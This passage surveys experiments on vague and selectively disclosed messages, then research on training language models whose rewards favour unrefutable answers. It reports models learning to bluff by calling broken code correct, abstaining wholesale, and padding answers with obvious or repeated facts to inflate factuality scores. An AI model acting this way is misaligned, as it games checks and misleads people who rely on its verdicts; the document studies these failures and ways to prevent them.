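Here the ban silences only the sender with a 1. That sender's "1 to 5" rules out only 0, and it leads a naive receiver to guess 3, which is further from the truth than the 2.5 they would guess with no message. Senders with a 2, 3 or 4 switch from a misleading range to the exact number. Naive receivers' average error falls from 1.25 to 0.67.

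Sophisticated receivers can work out the true value from a range but not from silence. Under the ban, they therefore guess 0.5 whether the value is 0 or 1, and their average error rises from zero to 0.17. If 43% of receivers are naive, as in the experiment, the ban still lowers the average error across all receivers from 0.54 to 0.38.

In the experiment, naive receivers' errors were 0.25 smaller in the precise version. This difference was statistically significant but less than half of what the model predicts for fully naive receivers. Sophisticated receivers' errors were 0.14 larger, and errors across all receivers were 0.06 smaller, but both of these differences could be due to chance.

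Deversi and colleagues blame a few senders for the weak overall result. In 12 of the 1,185 rounds, a sender with a 5 stayed silent, and 11 of these were in the precise version. No receiver has good reason to guess 5 after silence, so each of these rounds produced a very large error. When they kept only the 70% of rounds in which senders acted as the model predicts, errors were significantly smaller in the precise version, by 0.16.

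They made this restriction after seeing the results, which weakens the evidence. They defend it by arguing that marketers and lawyers choose their words more carefully than laboratory participants do. Naive receivers benefited with or without the restriction, and also under most of the other ways they tried to classify receivers as naive. The evidence that receivers as a whole benefited is weaker.

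Some real rules work like the ban. The German product tester Stiftung Warentest gives each product an exact mark and a broad category such as "very good". A company can keep the result to itself, but if it advertises the category, it must also state the mark. Deversi and colleagues point out that such a rule can be easier to enforce than a duty to disclose, because a regulator can see that a statement is vague but may not be able to tell whether a silent company is hiding something.

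Every sender in the experiment knew the exact number, but Deversi and colleagues acknowledge that organisations sometimes use vague statements to convey real uncertainty. Forcing organisations to be exact in those cases would leave receivers more confident than the evidence warrants.

### Senders with other motives

All the senders in Munich wanted the highest possible guess. In *Communication with evidence in the lab* (2018), Hagenbach and Perez-Richet varied what senders wanted, using games in which senders could disclose part of the truth. Senders disclosed everything when their interests matched the receiver's and sent vague messages when they did not.

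Receivers did worse, and senders better, when the senders' wishes formed a circle, such as A wanting to pass for B, B for C and C for A. A receiver who reads "A or B" can safely assume A if A wants to pass for B but B doesn't want to pass for A, but has no safe assumption if each wants to pass for the other. The centrist incumbent in the earlier example benefits similarly, because the voter has no obvious worst case to assume.

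Senders may also dislike deceiving people, even when they would gain from it. In *Evidence Games: Lying Aversion and Commitment*, Osun and Ozbay tested a theorem by Hart and colleagues that a receiver gains nothing by promising rewards in advance. But in their experiment, receivers who could commit to a reward scheme judged senders more accurately, and senders earned more overall. Osun and Ozbay attribute this to lying aversion, meaning that some people will show unfavourable evidence even if it lowers their reward.

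The example of the professor and the dean shows how such a promise might help. Without one, the dean pays 50 to every professor who shows nothing, including those worth 30 who are hiding a rejection letter and those worth 60 who have no evidence. Suppose that hiding the letter feels as bad to a professor as losing 15 in salary. The dean can promise 55 for showing nothing and 40 for showing a rejection. Hiding the letter then raises the professor's salary by 15, which only makes up for the discomfort, so a professor who prefers the truth when the two options are equally good will show it.

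The dean's error is now 5 for professors with no evidence and 10 for those with a rejection, down from 10 and 20. The average squared error falls from 150 to 37.5. The promise has to be binding here too, since a dean who saw the letter would want to pay only 30. The average salary doesn't change, so this example explains the better judgements in the experiment but not the higher rewards.

In *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence*, Farina, Fréchette and colleagues also found senders who disclosed more than a selfish person would. Their experiment compared hiding evidence with choosing the most flattering pieces from a larger pool. Receivers were too optimistic by similar amounts in both cases. Selection misled them more overall because senders selected flattering evidence far more often than they hid evidence.

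### When senders can lie

Vague messages have a different role if senders are also free to lie. Serra-Garcia, van Damme and Potters (2010), in *Hiding an Inconvenient Truth*, studied pairs of players who each decided whether to contribute to a joint project. The project's value was low, medium or high, with equal probability, and only one player, the leader, knew which. The leader chose first and could send a message about the value. The follower saw the leader's choice and message before deciding.

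The inconvenient truth was a medium value, because a follower who knew of it had a reason not to contribute. At that value, both players earned 90 points if both contributed and 40 if neither did, but a follower who let the leader contribute alone earned 100. A follower who thought that medium and high were equally likely did better on average by contributing, which gained 20 points if the value was high and lost only 10 if it was medium.

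The experiment had 96 participants, split equally between a version without messages, a version with exact messages only, and a version in which leaders could also name several values or send a blank message. When only exact messages were available, leaders who knew the value was medium lied more than 70% of the time. They claimed it was high in 63% of cases. When they could be vague, this figure fell to about 28%, and about 40% of their messages were vague, usually blank or "medium or high".

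These vague messages should have made followers suspicious, because leaders who knew that the value was high said "high" 78% of the time. When a leader contributed and said "medium or high", the value was high in only 7% of cases. Yet when the leader had contributed, 71% of followers also contributed after "medium or high", compared with 79% after a blank message and 87% after "high".

Naive reading of vague messages cannot be the whole explanation, because 74% of followers contributed even when a contributing leader openly said "medium", compared with 33% when only exact messages were available. With eight possible messages, followers seem to have ignored them and copied the leader's action. This did not reduce joint earnings, which stayed close to the level without messages.

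People can also be deliberately vague to help a group. Agranov and Schotter studied players who all gained from coordinating but disagreed about how, because each way of coordinating favoured some players over others. A well-meaning announcer could get better results by describing the payoffs vaguely, since this hid the inequality.

*Communication-Enhancing Vagueness* (Wood, 2022) reports the result that differs most from the Munich experiment. In its game, the sender saw a number from 1 to 5 and sent a message to the receiver, who then chose a number. The receiver earned most by matching the true number, while the sender earned most if the receiver chose a number 2 higher than the true one. In the basic version, senders could only name an exact number, true or false. In the richer version, they could also say "1, 2 or 3", "2, 3 or 4" or "3, 4 or 5". If all players were selfish and fully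 rational, no message would convey any information in either version.

The 42 students who played were neither so selfish nor so sceptical. In the basic version, 51% of messages were "5". The true number behind them averaged 3.28, barely above the 3 that a receiver would expect without any message. When ranges were available, senders used them 45% of the time, and the exact messages became more accurate:

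| Exact message | Average true number, exact messages only | Average true number, ranges also available |
|---|---|---|
| "4" | 2.53 | 3.36 |
| "5" | 3.28 | 3.58 |

Receivers also trusted the message "5" more. After reading it, they chose 3.79 on average, up from 3.47, and they overestimated the true number by about 0.2 in both versions.

The exact messages improved because many senders with low numbers stopped claiming a 4 or 5 and sent a range instead. A sender with a 1 could say "1, 2 or 3", which exaggerates without being false. Wood estimates that about a quarter of the participants cared enough about honesty to prefer this to an exact lie. Other senders used false ranges, and only 57% of all the ranges were true. That is no more than if senders had chosen them at random, since each range covers three of the five numbers.

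In Wood's model, much of the added trust came from receivers thinking fewer steps ahead when the choice of messages was more complicated, so some of it may have had nothing to do with honesty.

Wood's finding and the Munich one are compatible because vague messages replaced different things. Senders in Munich could not lie, so without using a range they had to tell the exact truth or stay silent. Many of Wood's senders would have told an exact lie if they had not been vague. The experiment by Serra-Garcia and colleagues shows the same effect. When a leader contributed and said that the value was high, the statement was true 64% of the time if only exact messages were available and 79% if vague ones were too.

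But people who lie less do not necessarily exaggerate less. Sun and Papadokonstantaki, in *Lying Aversion and Vague Communication*, had people report a random number from 1 to 10 by ticking boxes on a screen. Their pay depended on a number drawn at random from the boxes they ticked. Someone who saw a 3 could truthfully tick 3, 9 and 10 and be paid for about 7 on average.

In one group of 97 anonymous participants, 43% lied when they could tick only one box, and 31% lied when they could tick several. But the average report rose from 7.6 to 8.1 when they could tick several, even further above the expected true average of about 5.5. Vagueness was more common when people had a reputation to protect. In sessions where the experimenters knew their names, 75% used it, compared with about half in anonymous sessions.

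Many real statements fall between these two settings because a receiver can check only part of them. In *Communication with Partially Verifiable Information* (Burdea, Montero and Sefton, 2023), senders made two claims and receivers could verify at most one. Receivers did better with this limited evidence than with none. But if checks are good enough to stop people from lying, allowing vague answers no longer has the benefit Wood found, and senders who know the exact answer can still use vague ones to mislead, as they did in Munich.

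## A model paid for a verdict that no test can refute

In software testing, too, a receiver can check only some of a sender's claims. One failed test proves that a program has a bug, but passing any number of tests doesn't prove that it has none. A model that reviews programs can therefore call a faulty one "correct" without being caught whenever the tests miss the fault. The claim is precise, since any bug would make it false, but it is as safe as a vague claim because the check cannot contradict it.

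To find out when training teaches a model to exploit this, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, gave small language models short Python functions to judge. Half the functions were right and half contained one deliberate change that broke them. The model could give either of two answers:

- "Correct", with no justification. This earns a reward of b, whether or not it is true.
- "Buggy", with a counterexample, meaning an input on which the function goes wrong. This earns r if a checker accepts the counterexample and nothing if it doesn't.

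The checker runs the function and a known correct version on the same input, and accepts the counterexample if the function crashes or gives a different result. One of the functions finds a given term of an arithmetic progression, and its broken version subtracts 2 instead of 1. If the progression starts at 1 and rises by 2, the fifth term is 9 but the broken function returns 7, so that input is a valid counterexample.

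A working function has no counterexample, so answering "buggy" receives no reward. Answering "correct" for a broken function is false but still receives a reward of b. Bottman and Oblomkov call this answer a bluff, and they call "buggy" with a counterexample an attempt. Running the full set of tests would have exposed every bluff, but they deliberately left the tests out of the reward so that each broken function could represent one whose bug real tests miss.

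### When an attempt earns more than a bluff

Let p be the share of attempts on broken functions that the checker accepts. An attempt then receives an average reward of pr, and a bluff always receives b. GRPO compares each answer's reward with the average of its group, so it favors whichever has the higher average reward. Suppose p is 0.7, r is 1, and a group of eight answers contains four attempts and four bluffs.

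| | b = 0.5 | b = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Average reward of an attempt (pr) | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Reward of a bluff (b) | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| pr/b | 1.4 | 0.875 |
| Expected group average | 0.6 | 0.75 |
| Attempts, relative to that average | +0.1 | −0.05 |
| Bluffs, relative to that average | −0.1 | +0.05 |

When b is 0.5, training makes attempts more likely. But when b is 0.8, a model with the same skill learns to bluff, because finding a real bug 70% of the time gives less reward on average than a certain 0.8. A different mix of attempts and bluffs would change how strongly training pushes the model, but not in which direction. So the simple prediction is that honest attempts persist if pr/b is greater than 1.

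This leaves out the functions that work. On those, "correct" is the right answer, and training makes it more likely. A model's verdicts on different functions depend on the same weights, so the change spills over and makes it more likely to call broken functions correct too. Bottman and Oblomkov show that, to a first approximation, a training step makes the model more honest about broken functions exactly when

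p̃r/b > 1 + κ

Here κ (kappa) is the pull from the working functions. On the code task it equals s × Wₒ/Wₜ, and its parts have the following meanings:

- Wₒ and Wₜ measure how unsettled the model's verdicts are on working and broken functions respectively. A function that the model calls buggy with probability h adds h(1 − h), which is a quarter if the verdict is a coin toss and zero if it is always the same.
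- s is how far an update on a working function moves the verdict on a broken one, relative to an update on another broken function.
- p̃ is the success rate p, weighted towards functions on which the model still gives both verdicts.

For one of their code models, Wₒ/Wₜ was 1.04 before training and s was 0.89, which makes κ about 0.92. At that κ, a ratio of 1.4, as in the left column above, would be too low for honesty to rise at first. With a success rate of 0.7 and r at 1, b would have to be below about 0.36 for honesty to rise at first.

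Both sides of the condition change during training. The success rate rises if the model gets better at finding counterexamples. The pull κ shrinks as the model settles on "correct" for the functions that work, because the algorithm then has no differing verdicts to compare within a group. A run that starts between 1 and 1 + κ should therefore become less honest and then recover, if any attempts remain by the time κ has fallen.

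### Runs on logic, code and school mathematics

Most of the experiments used logic puzzles written in Datalog, a simple language of facts and rules. The model has to say whether a goal follows from the facts. It can support "derivable" with a proof, and "underivable" with a list of everything that does follow. A checker can test both kinds of evidence, but Bottman and Oblomkov gave a reward of 0.6 for "derivable" without a valid proof, so that it stood in for "correct". They also trained a model on grade-school mathematics problems with "I don't know" as the safe answer.

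They measured honesty as the share of underivable goals or broken functions that the model identified as such, or the share of math problems that it answered. A run survived if this share ended at 60% or more, and collapsed if it ended at 20% or less. Of the pr/b values at which all of a starting model's runs had the same outcome, the table gives the nearest one on each side of the threshold.

| Task and starting model | p before training | All runs collapsed at pr/b of | All runs survived at pr/b of |
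|---|---|---|---|
| Logic, proofs two levels deep | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| The same model after extra training | 0.86 | 0.60 | 1.10 |
| Logic, proofs three levels deep | 0.66 | 0.80 | 1.07 |
| The same model after extra training | 0.77 | None found | 1.07 |
| Code, Qwen2.5-Coder (3 billion parameters) | 0.735 | 0.95 | 2.00 |
| Code, Phi-3.5-mini | 0.708 | 0.95 | 2.00 |
| School mathematics | 0.701 | 0.78 | 0.94 |

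No run with pr/b above 1 collapsed. That is a good result for a rule that has no fitted constants and needs only a success rate measured before training. But the result locates the threshold only loosely. On code, the gap spans 0.95 to 2, and most range endpoints rest on a single run. Some runs also survived slightly below 1, which the simple rule does not predict.

In the code runs with the Qwen model, the outcome changed as the ratio rose. Before training, the model called 66% of broken functions buggy and 80% of working ones correct.

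| pr/b | Broken functions called buggy at step 10 | At step 30 | At step 100 | Working functions called correct at step 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 22% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| 1.25 | 26% | 0% | 39% | 97% |
| 2 | 51% | 70% | 74% | 79% |
| 3 | 87% | 100% | 93% | 45% |

At 1.25 the model almost stopped reporting bugs, then began to report more again. The condition with κ predicts this early dip. To test the explanation, Bottman and Oblomkov repeated the run at 1.25 without working functions, which removes κ. The dip disappeared, and by step 10 the model called 92% of broken functions buggy. But by step 30 it also called every working function buggy.

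Honesty dipped less on the easier logic puzzles. In the runs at 1.07 and 1.25, it fell from 99% to between 84% and 94%, then recovered to at least 94%.

A ratio of 3 caused a different problem. The Qwen model found nearly all the bugs but called more than half of the working functions buggy, and Phi-3.5-mini called about half of them buggy. These false alarms received no reward, since no counterexample to a working function can pass the check. They came from the same spillover in the opposite direction, as the strong push towards "buggy" on broken functions carried over to working ones. Bottman and Oblomkov estimate from measurements taken before training that a model gets worse on working functions above a ratio of about 2.2, while honesty rises from the start only above about 2.1. That leaves almost no ratio at which a model improves steadily on broken functions without getting worse on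 working ones.

A designer might try to fix this by giving no reward for an unchecked verdict. This works on the logic puzzles, where evidence exists for both answers, and models trained that way stayed at least 90% honest. On code, it would remove the only reward that keeps the model calling working functions "correct". The run without working functions suggests that the model would then call everything buggy.

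### Why a real checker helps

The logic runs that survived below 1 did so because the model got better at the task. To show this, Bottman and Oblomkov compared the checker with a lottery in which "underivable" earned r with probability p, regardless of the model's evidence. The lottery's average reward matched the checker's at the start, but giving better evidence didn't increase the reward.

At a ratio of 0.95, all eight runs, four with the checker and four with the lottery, became less honest at first. After 160 steps, the checked runs had recovered to 68–85%, while the lottery runs were at 1% or less. Across nine matched pairs below the threshold, five of the checked runs survived and all nine lottery runs collapsed.

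In the runs at 0.95, an attempt had to succeed about 81% of the time to earn as much as a bluff. The model started at 77% and reached 86% or 87% with the checker. The improvement was mostly real, since choosing easier puzzles accounted for only about 1 point of a 12-point gain in the last training steps. At 0.80, attempts needed to succeed about 97% of the time, and the checked runs collapsed too.

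The race in the title is between the model's improvement and the spread of bluffing, because bluffs crowd out the attempts the model needs to improve. If its success rate passes b/r while it still makes enough attempts, honesty recovers. Bottman and Oblomkov simulated this race and recorded the forecast for the harder puzzles at a ratio of 0.92 before running them. The forecast was that each checked run had a 4% to 13% chance of surviving and that every lottery run would collapse. None of the three checked runs survived, though they ended at 20% to 47% honest, and honesty in all three lottery runs fell to almost zero. The commitment theorem has no such race because it takes the sender's evidence as fixed, whereas training changes how much evidence a model can produce.

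Because the race depends on early attempts, it may help to reward the model generously at first. In one run on the easier puzzles, Bottman and Oblomkov trained the model for 100 steps at a ratio of 3, then cut the ratio to 0.95. The model stayed at least 89% honest for the next 100 steps. Models trained at 0.95 from the start fell to between 6% and 48% honest before recovering.

The schedule made a larger difference on the harder puzzles. There the generous phase rewarded only valid evidence and raised the success rate from 0.66 to 0.77. With the payoffs used after the cut, this raised the ratio from 0.92 to 1.07. Three runs from the generously trained model stayed at least 67% honest, while the three that began with the lower reward had fallen to between 4% and 15% by step 40. Bottman and Oblomkov recommend cutting the reward once the model's current success rate times r/b is above 1. They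 tested only one generously trained model at each difficulty, so the advice needs more trials.

### What a collapsed model still represents

A model that outputs "derivable" every time might have lost the ability to distinguish the two kinds of puzzle. Bottman and Oblomkov checked this with a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes a model's internal activations as input. They fitted it before training on the easier puzzles, where it was 99% accurate, and then applied it unchanged to ten collapsed models.

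Given one derivable and one underivable puzzle, the probe still scored the derivable one higher 92% to 99% of the time. But the scores of underivable puzzles had moved towards "derivable", and with its original cutoff the probe misclassified more than half of them in every collapsed model. A new probe fitted to each collapsed model was at least 97.5% accurate.

So training had changed the verdict without erasing the model's internal distinction between the puzzles. Outside evidence like this can separate evasion from ignorance. It does not show that a collapsed model could still write out valid evidence for "underivable", which is harder than telling the puzzles apart. The separation in collapsed models was somewhat weaker on the harder puzzles, where the original probe was only 90% accurate.

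### "I don't know" as the safe answer

Calling a broken function correct is always false. "I don't know" may be true, but a reference answer can't refute it either.

Ordinary grading gives a model no reason to use this safe answer. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, point out that most tests award 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". Even a guess with a 1% chance of being right then has a higher expected score than abstaining. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for abstaining, and the other gave only partial credit. Such grading also gives no credit for leaving out a doubtful detail that the question asks for, so it discourages vagueness as well as abstention.

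This can make a less reliable model look better. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a later version of the argument, compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA's short factual questions. The older o4-mini answers nearly everything and is wrong more than three-quarters of the time. It still has slightly higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini, which makes far fewer errors because it often abstains.

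A penalty for errors changes the incentive. Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, train models with a reward of +1 for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −λ for a wrong answer, a method they call Reinforced Hesitation. If a model's answer has a probability q of being right, answering earns more than abstaining when

q − λ(1 − q) > 0, so q > λ/(1 + λ)

The threshold is 50% for a penalty of 1, 75% for a penalty of 3 and 90% for a penalty of 9. Ordinary grading has no penalty, so the threshold is zero.

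This is the rule for bluffs in another form. Adding λ to all three rewards makes them 1 + λ, λ and 0, which doesn't affect GRPO because the group average rises by the same amount. The safe answer then earns b = λ and a correct answer earns r = 1 + λ, so pr/b > 1 exactly when p > λ/(1 + λ).

Telling a trained model about the penalty is much less effective than training it with the penalty. Mohamadi and colleagues told 11 leading models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, that they would lose up to 100 points for a wrong answer. With a 100-point penalty, a model should answer only if it is more than 99% sure. The models typically abstained less than 1% of the time and got more than 10% of answers wrong.

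Kalai and colleagues found that four models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, abstained more on SimpleQA as the stated penalty for wrong answers rose. But with penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero, so they would have done better by never answering.

Mohamadi and colleagues trained a model with 1.7 billion parameters on logic puzzles about people who always lie or always tell the truth. Without the penalty, it got about 15% of the puzzles wrong and almost never abstained. With penalties of 1, 2 or 5, it got fewer than 2% wrong and abstained far more often on hard puzzles than on easy ones. The same trade-off between errors and abstentions appeared on medical questions, including a test set the model had not trained on.

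### When paid abstention crowds out answers

An abstention is honest if the model would probably have been wrong. For a larger model on competition mathematics problems, the balance shifts with the penalty.

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | About 89% | 11.4% | Almost none |
| 1 | 87.6% | 6.25% | About 6% |
| 10 | About 63% | 2.75% | 34.4% |

A penalty of 1 removed about five wrong answers and about one correct answer per 100 problems. A penalty of 10 removed nearly nine wrong answers and about 26 correct ones. The higher penalty may suit medical advice, where one error can do more harm than many refusals, but most of the additional abstentions replaced answers that would have been right.

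Asking again can recover some of the answers lost to abstention. Mohamadi and colleagues gave the model trained with a penalty of 1 up to 64 tries at each logic puzzle, stopping at its first answer. Abstentions fell from 19.5% to 0.5% and correct answers rose from 77.5% to 92.5%, so the model could solve many of the puzzles it had first abstained on. They also gave each puzzle to the most cautious model first, then to progressively less cautious ones until one answered. This gave 88.1% correct answers with an average of 2.2 queries per puzzle.

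Larger penalties can make a model stop answering altogether. With a penalty of 10, abstention on the easy logic puzzles rose to 97% after about 80 steps, then fell back to 10% by step 300. With a penalty of 20, the model eventually abstained on everything. Mohamadi and colleagues interpret the temporary rise as the model learning where to abstain. Bottman and Oblomkov suggest that abstentions compete with improving answers, which would explain both outcomes, but nobody has run the lottery comparison on these puzzles.

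Their runs on school mathematics fit that account. At the start, 70.1% of the model's answers were correct, so answering and abstaining would score the same on average at a penalty of 2.34.

| Penalty | Accuracy needed for answering to pay | Abstentions after 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 37% | 1% and 3% in two runs |
| 1.9 | 65% | 3% |
| 2.9 | 75% | 6% |
| 9.4 | 90% | At least 99% in two runs |

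By the simple rule, the model should have stopped answering at a penalty of 2.9, but its accuracy passed 75% within 40 steps and it kept answering. At a penalty of 9.4, its accuracy reached only 77% to 80% before it stopped answering. It then abstained even on problems it had solved in all eight tries before training, although by the threshold λ/(1 + λ) it should have kept answering those.

The threshold applies to one question at a time, but training on one question also changes behaviour on others. Suppose half of the questions are easy, with a 90% chance of success, and half are hard, with a 20% chance. A correct answer earns 1, an abstention 0.6 and a wrong answer 0. The best policy is to answer the easy questions and abstain on the hard ones, which earns 0.75 on average. Compared with abstaining, answering earns an average of 0.3 more on an easy question and 0.4 less on a hard one. If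 each update moved the tendency to answer equally on all questions, the losses on hard questions would outweigh the gains on easy ones, and the model would drift towards abstaining on everything, which earns 0.6.

Once a model abstains every time, GRPO has no answers left to reinforce. Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* that the training signal shrinks towards zero as a model nears always choosing the same option. In their maze experiment, a small neural network could try to reach a goal for a reward of 1 or go to an easily reached safe square for a smaller reward. It soon went to the safe square every time when the reward there was 0.3 or more, and almost stopped going there when the reward was 0.1. Only a narrow range in between gave a useful mixture of the two choices.

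They changed the objective to keep the signal alive. If S is the probability of success, E the probability of an error and c the reward for the safe option, training maximizes

(1 − c) log S + c log(1 − E)

The first logarithm falls without limit as S approaches zero, so a model that always takes the safe option is still pushed strongly towards trying. On AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, a model trained this way with c at 0.8 answered 8.9% of problems wrongly, compared with 79.1% for one trained with no reward for abstaining. Its success rate was only 3.1 percentage points lower, so most of its abstentions replaced wrong answers, even though c was set high. The training algorithm is at least partly responsible for the collapse in the other experiments, which was not an unavoidable result of rewarding abstention.

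### From two verdicts to ordinary prose

Bottman and Oblomkov's models had between 1.5 and 3.8 billion parameters and trained for at most 200 steps, so nobody knows whether the thresholds hold for much larger models. The threshold also depends on the version of GRPO. Their version subtracts the group's average reward, but the original also divides by the spread of rewards within the group. On the easier logic puzzles, they calculate that this division would lower the threshold from a ratio of about 1 to 0.77, but they did not train a model that way.

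The larger gap is between a fixed verdict and free writing. In these tasks the model chooses between two options, usually in the first words of its answer, and the designer sets the reward for each. A model writing a paragraph can hedge one claim, widen another and leave out a third. It can also give a coarser answer, whereas these tasks allow only a full answer or none. Nobody sets a reward b for each of these choices, so the reward for a vague claim depends on how often the verifier accepts it.

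The comparison of expected rewards still applies. If an exact claim passes with probability p and earns r, and a vaguer one passes with probability v and earns u, training favours the exact claim when pr > vu. In the code task, r could be larger than b to make up for the risk of a failed counterexample. If an accurate verifier gives every accepted claim the same credit, r equals u, and the exact claim can at best tie with a vaguer one that it implies.

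## Training on the share of claims that are true

The usual scores for long answers give every accepted claim the same credit. To compute factual precision, a language model splits the answer into atomic claims, which each contain one piece of information, and the score is the share that are true. Suppose an answer states that Marie Curie was born in Warsaw in 1869 and won two Nobel Prizes. Of these three claims, only the year is wrong, so the factual precision is 67%. Writing "in the 1860s" instead would raise it to 100%.

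*Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026) describes how this kind of scoring developed. FActScore (2023) extracts claims in a way that suits only biographies. SAFE (2024) covers other subjects and discards claims irrelevant to the question. VeriScore (2024) has no relevance check, because its designers argued that the check threw out many verifiable claims. It extracts only verifiable claims and compares them with web search results.

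VeriScore should therefore ignore a sentence that no evidence could contradict, such as one calling Curie's life "deeply inspiring". But a vague date such as "in the 1860s" is verifiable, and it counts as much as the exact date would.

The score also affects which claims are worth including. Suppose S of an answer's T claims are supported, and the writer considers adding one that has a probability q of being supported. The expected precision becomes (S + q)/(T + 1), which is higher than S/T only if q is greater than S/T, the share already supported. If 80% of an answer's claims are supported, adding an important fact that is 75% certain lowers the expected score, while adding a trivial fact that is almost certain raises it.

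Some evaluations also reward the number of supported claims. They divide that number by a target K, cap the result at 1, and combine it with precision. K is usually the median number of claims in a set of models' answers. Amatya and colleagues found that changing the set could shift the combined score by more than 0.1 for identical answers.

### Obvious and repeated facts

A model asked for a biography of Joe Biden could write "Biden is a human" ten times and get a perfect score for factual precision. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) use this example in *CORE* to show how little that score can mean. They also trained two models, Mistral-7B and the much older and weaker GPT-2, to write biographies full of obvious facts or repetition. The table compares the models' FActScore results with and without Core, the correction the paper proposes.

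| Biographies | FActScore | FActScore with Core |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral, ordinary | 54.0% | 49.6% |
| Mistral, obvious facts | 83.0% | 36.2% |
| Mistral, repeated facts | 78.0% | 21.9% |
| GPT-2, obvious facts | 82.2% | 0.7% |
| GPT-2, repeated facts | 35.4% | 5.4% |

Without the correction, GPT-2's statements of the obvious look far more reliable than Mistral's normal writing. Repetition worked less well for GPT-2, probably because a model has to generate a true statement before it can repeat it.

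Core chooses which claims to check in three steps:

1. The user, or a language model, lists statements that hold for almost any subject of the same kind. For biographies these include "X is a person", "X exists" and "X is famous".
2. Another model estimates the probability P of each claim in the answer, given those statements, and the claim gets a weight of −log P. A claim with a probability of 99% weighs about 0.01, and one with a probability of 0.1% weighs about 6.9.
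3. Core selects the claims with the largest total weight, on condition that no selected claim implies another. It also leaves out claims that follow from the list.

If an answer says both that Michael Collins was a pilot and that he was the Command Module Pilot for Apollo 11, Core can count only one of these claims and gives priority to the second. Core counts none of the claims in an answer that just repeats "Biden is a human" ten times.

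Jiang, Zhang and colleagues also took ordinary biographies, made about half of the supported claims false, and added sentences from the models trained to pad. With enough padding, the corrupted biographies got higher FActScores than the originals, but never with Core.

The correction can also lower the scores of ordinary answers. On medical questions, it reduced Mistral's score from 83.4% to 71.3%. The weights determine only which claims count, so a selected claim gets full credit however imprecise it is. "Born in England" gets as much credit as "born in London", although the measure by Goren and colleagues would give the second a higher score.

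Some later metrics weight claims by importance. *MAD-Fact* (2025) divides the total weight of the true claims by the total weight of all claims. If a false central claim weighs 5 and ten true but trivial ones weigh 0.1 each, ordinary precision is 91% and weighted precision is 17%. *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others* (2025) also proposes scores that depend on importance. But an important claim can still be vague, so a birth date given as "in the 1860s" could keep its full weight.

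*Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?* (Ramprasad and Wallace, 2024) found that padding also inflates scores from metrics that compare a summary with its source document. Adding sentences with no content often raised scores more than switching to a more accurate summarizer did. Scores from a general language model asked to rate the summary were much harder to inflate, though the model sometimes relied on information from its training instead of the source.

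### Meta's reward for precision, detail and relevance

Researchers padded the text in these tests on purpose, but a model can learn the same tricks on its own during training. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem at Meta when they used VeriScore to reward a model in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*. The original VeriScore took about two minutes to check an answer, so they first built a version that took less than five seconds.

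They argue that precision alone is a poor reward because stating one correct fact earns the same perfect score as stating fifty without a mistake, and is much easier. Also rewarding the number of correct facts would not be enough, since a model could answer every question with the same accurate Wikipedia article.

Similarly, when asked who Leon Wildes was, one of their early models replied that he was an immigration attorney, said that details of his work were not readily available, and then listed many correct facts about immigration law. The answer was detailed and precise but contained almost no information about Wildes.

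Their reward therefore has three terms:

F/(T + 1) + λ log(1 + F) + μ · [answer preferred to the reference model's]

Here F is the number of supported claims and T is the total number of claims. The bracket equals 1 if a judge prefers the answer and 0 if not. λ and μ weight the second and third terms. An answer in the wrong format gets −1 instead.

- The precision term, F/(T + 1), rewards accuracy. The added 1 avoids division by zero when an answer contains no claims.
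- The detail term, λ log(1 + F), rewards further supported claims, but each one adds less than the one before.
- The relevance term rewards answers that address the question well. The judge is the model as it was before training, which writes its own answer and then decides which of the two is better.

The starting model was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The next table gives averages over six sets of questions for different versions of the reward. For the win rate, GPT-4o compared each trained model's answers with those of the starting model.

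| Terms in the reward | λ | μ | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | – | – | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 0 | 0 | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail | 0.01 | 0 | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 0 | 0.1 | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three | 0.01 | 0.1 | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
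| All three, more weight on detail | 0.1 | 0.1 | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

With the precision term alone, the answers became more accurate and contained more supported claims, but GPT-4o usually preferred the old ones. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues attributed this to facts that were less relevant to the question. Adding the detail term improved both factual measures, but GPT-4o preferred the new answers even less often. When they examined the answers, they found more general statements that were true but less pertinent.

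Adding the relevance term instead raised the win rate to 54.4%, with precision only 1.6 points lower and one fewer supported claim than with precision alone. The paper presents this version as its main model, so the headline result comes from a reward with no detail term. With all three terms and a small λ, the model gave a little more detail and still won slightly more than half of the comparisons. With the larger λ, it produced 88% more supported claims than the starting model, but the win rate fell below 50% again.

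The detail term is unlikely to explain the whole difference between the second and third rows. At λ = 0.01, going from 30.0 to 38.3 supported claims adds only about 0.002 to the reward. Judging by the averages, the precision term rose by about 0.04 between the two runs, although precision was rewarded in both. Chance differences in training may account for part of the gap.

### Shorter answers or more general ones

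Chen, Kulikov and colleagues warn that training for precision makes answers shorter and less detailed, but in their ablation every reward increased the number of supported claims. This may be because of the 1 added to the denominator of the precision term, which, as Amatya and colleagues point out, makes the reward rise with the number of claims when precision stays the same. If every claim is correct, an answer with one claim and an answer with fifty both score 1 under plain precision, but they score 0.5 and 0.98 under F/(T + 1).

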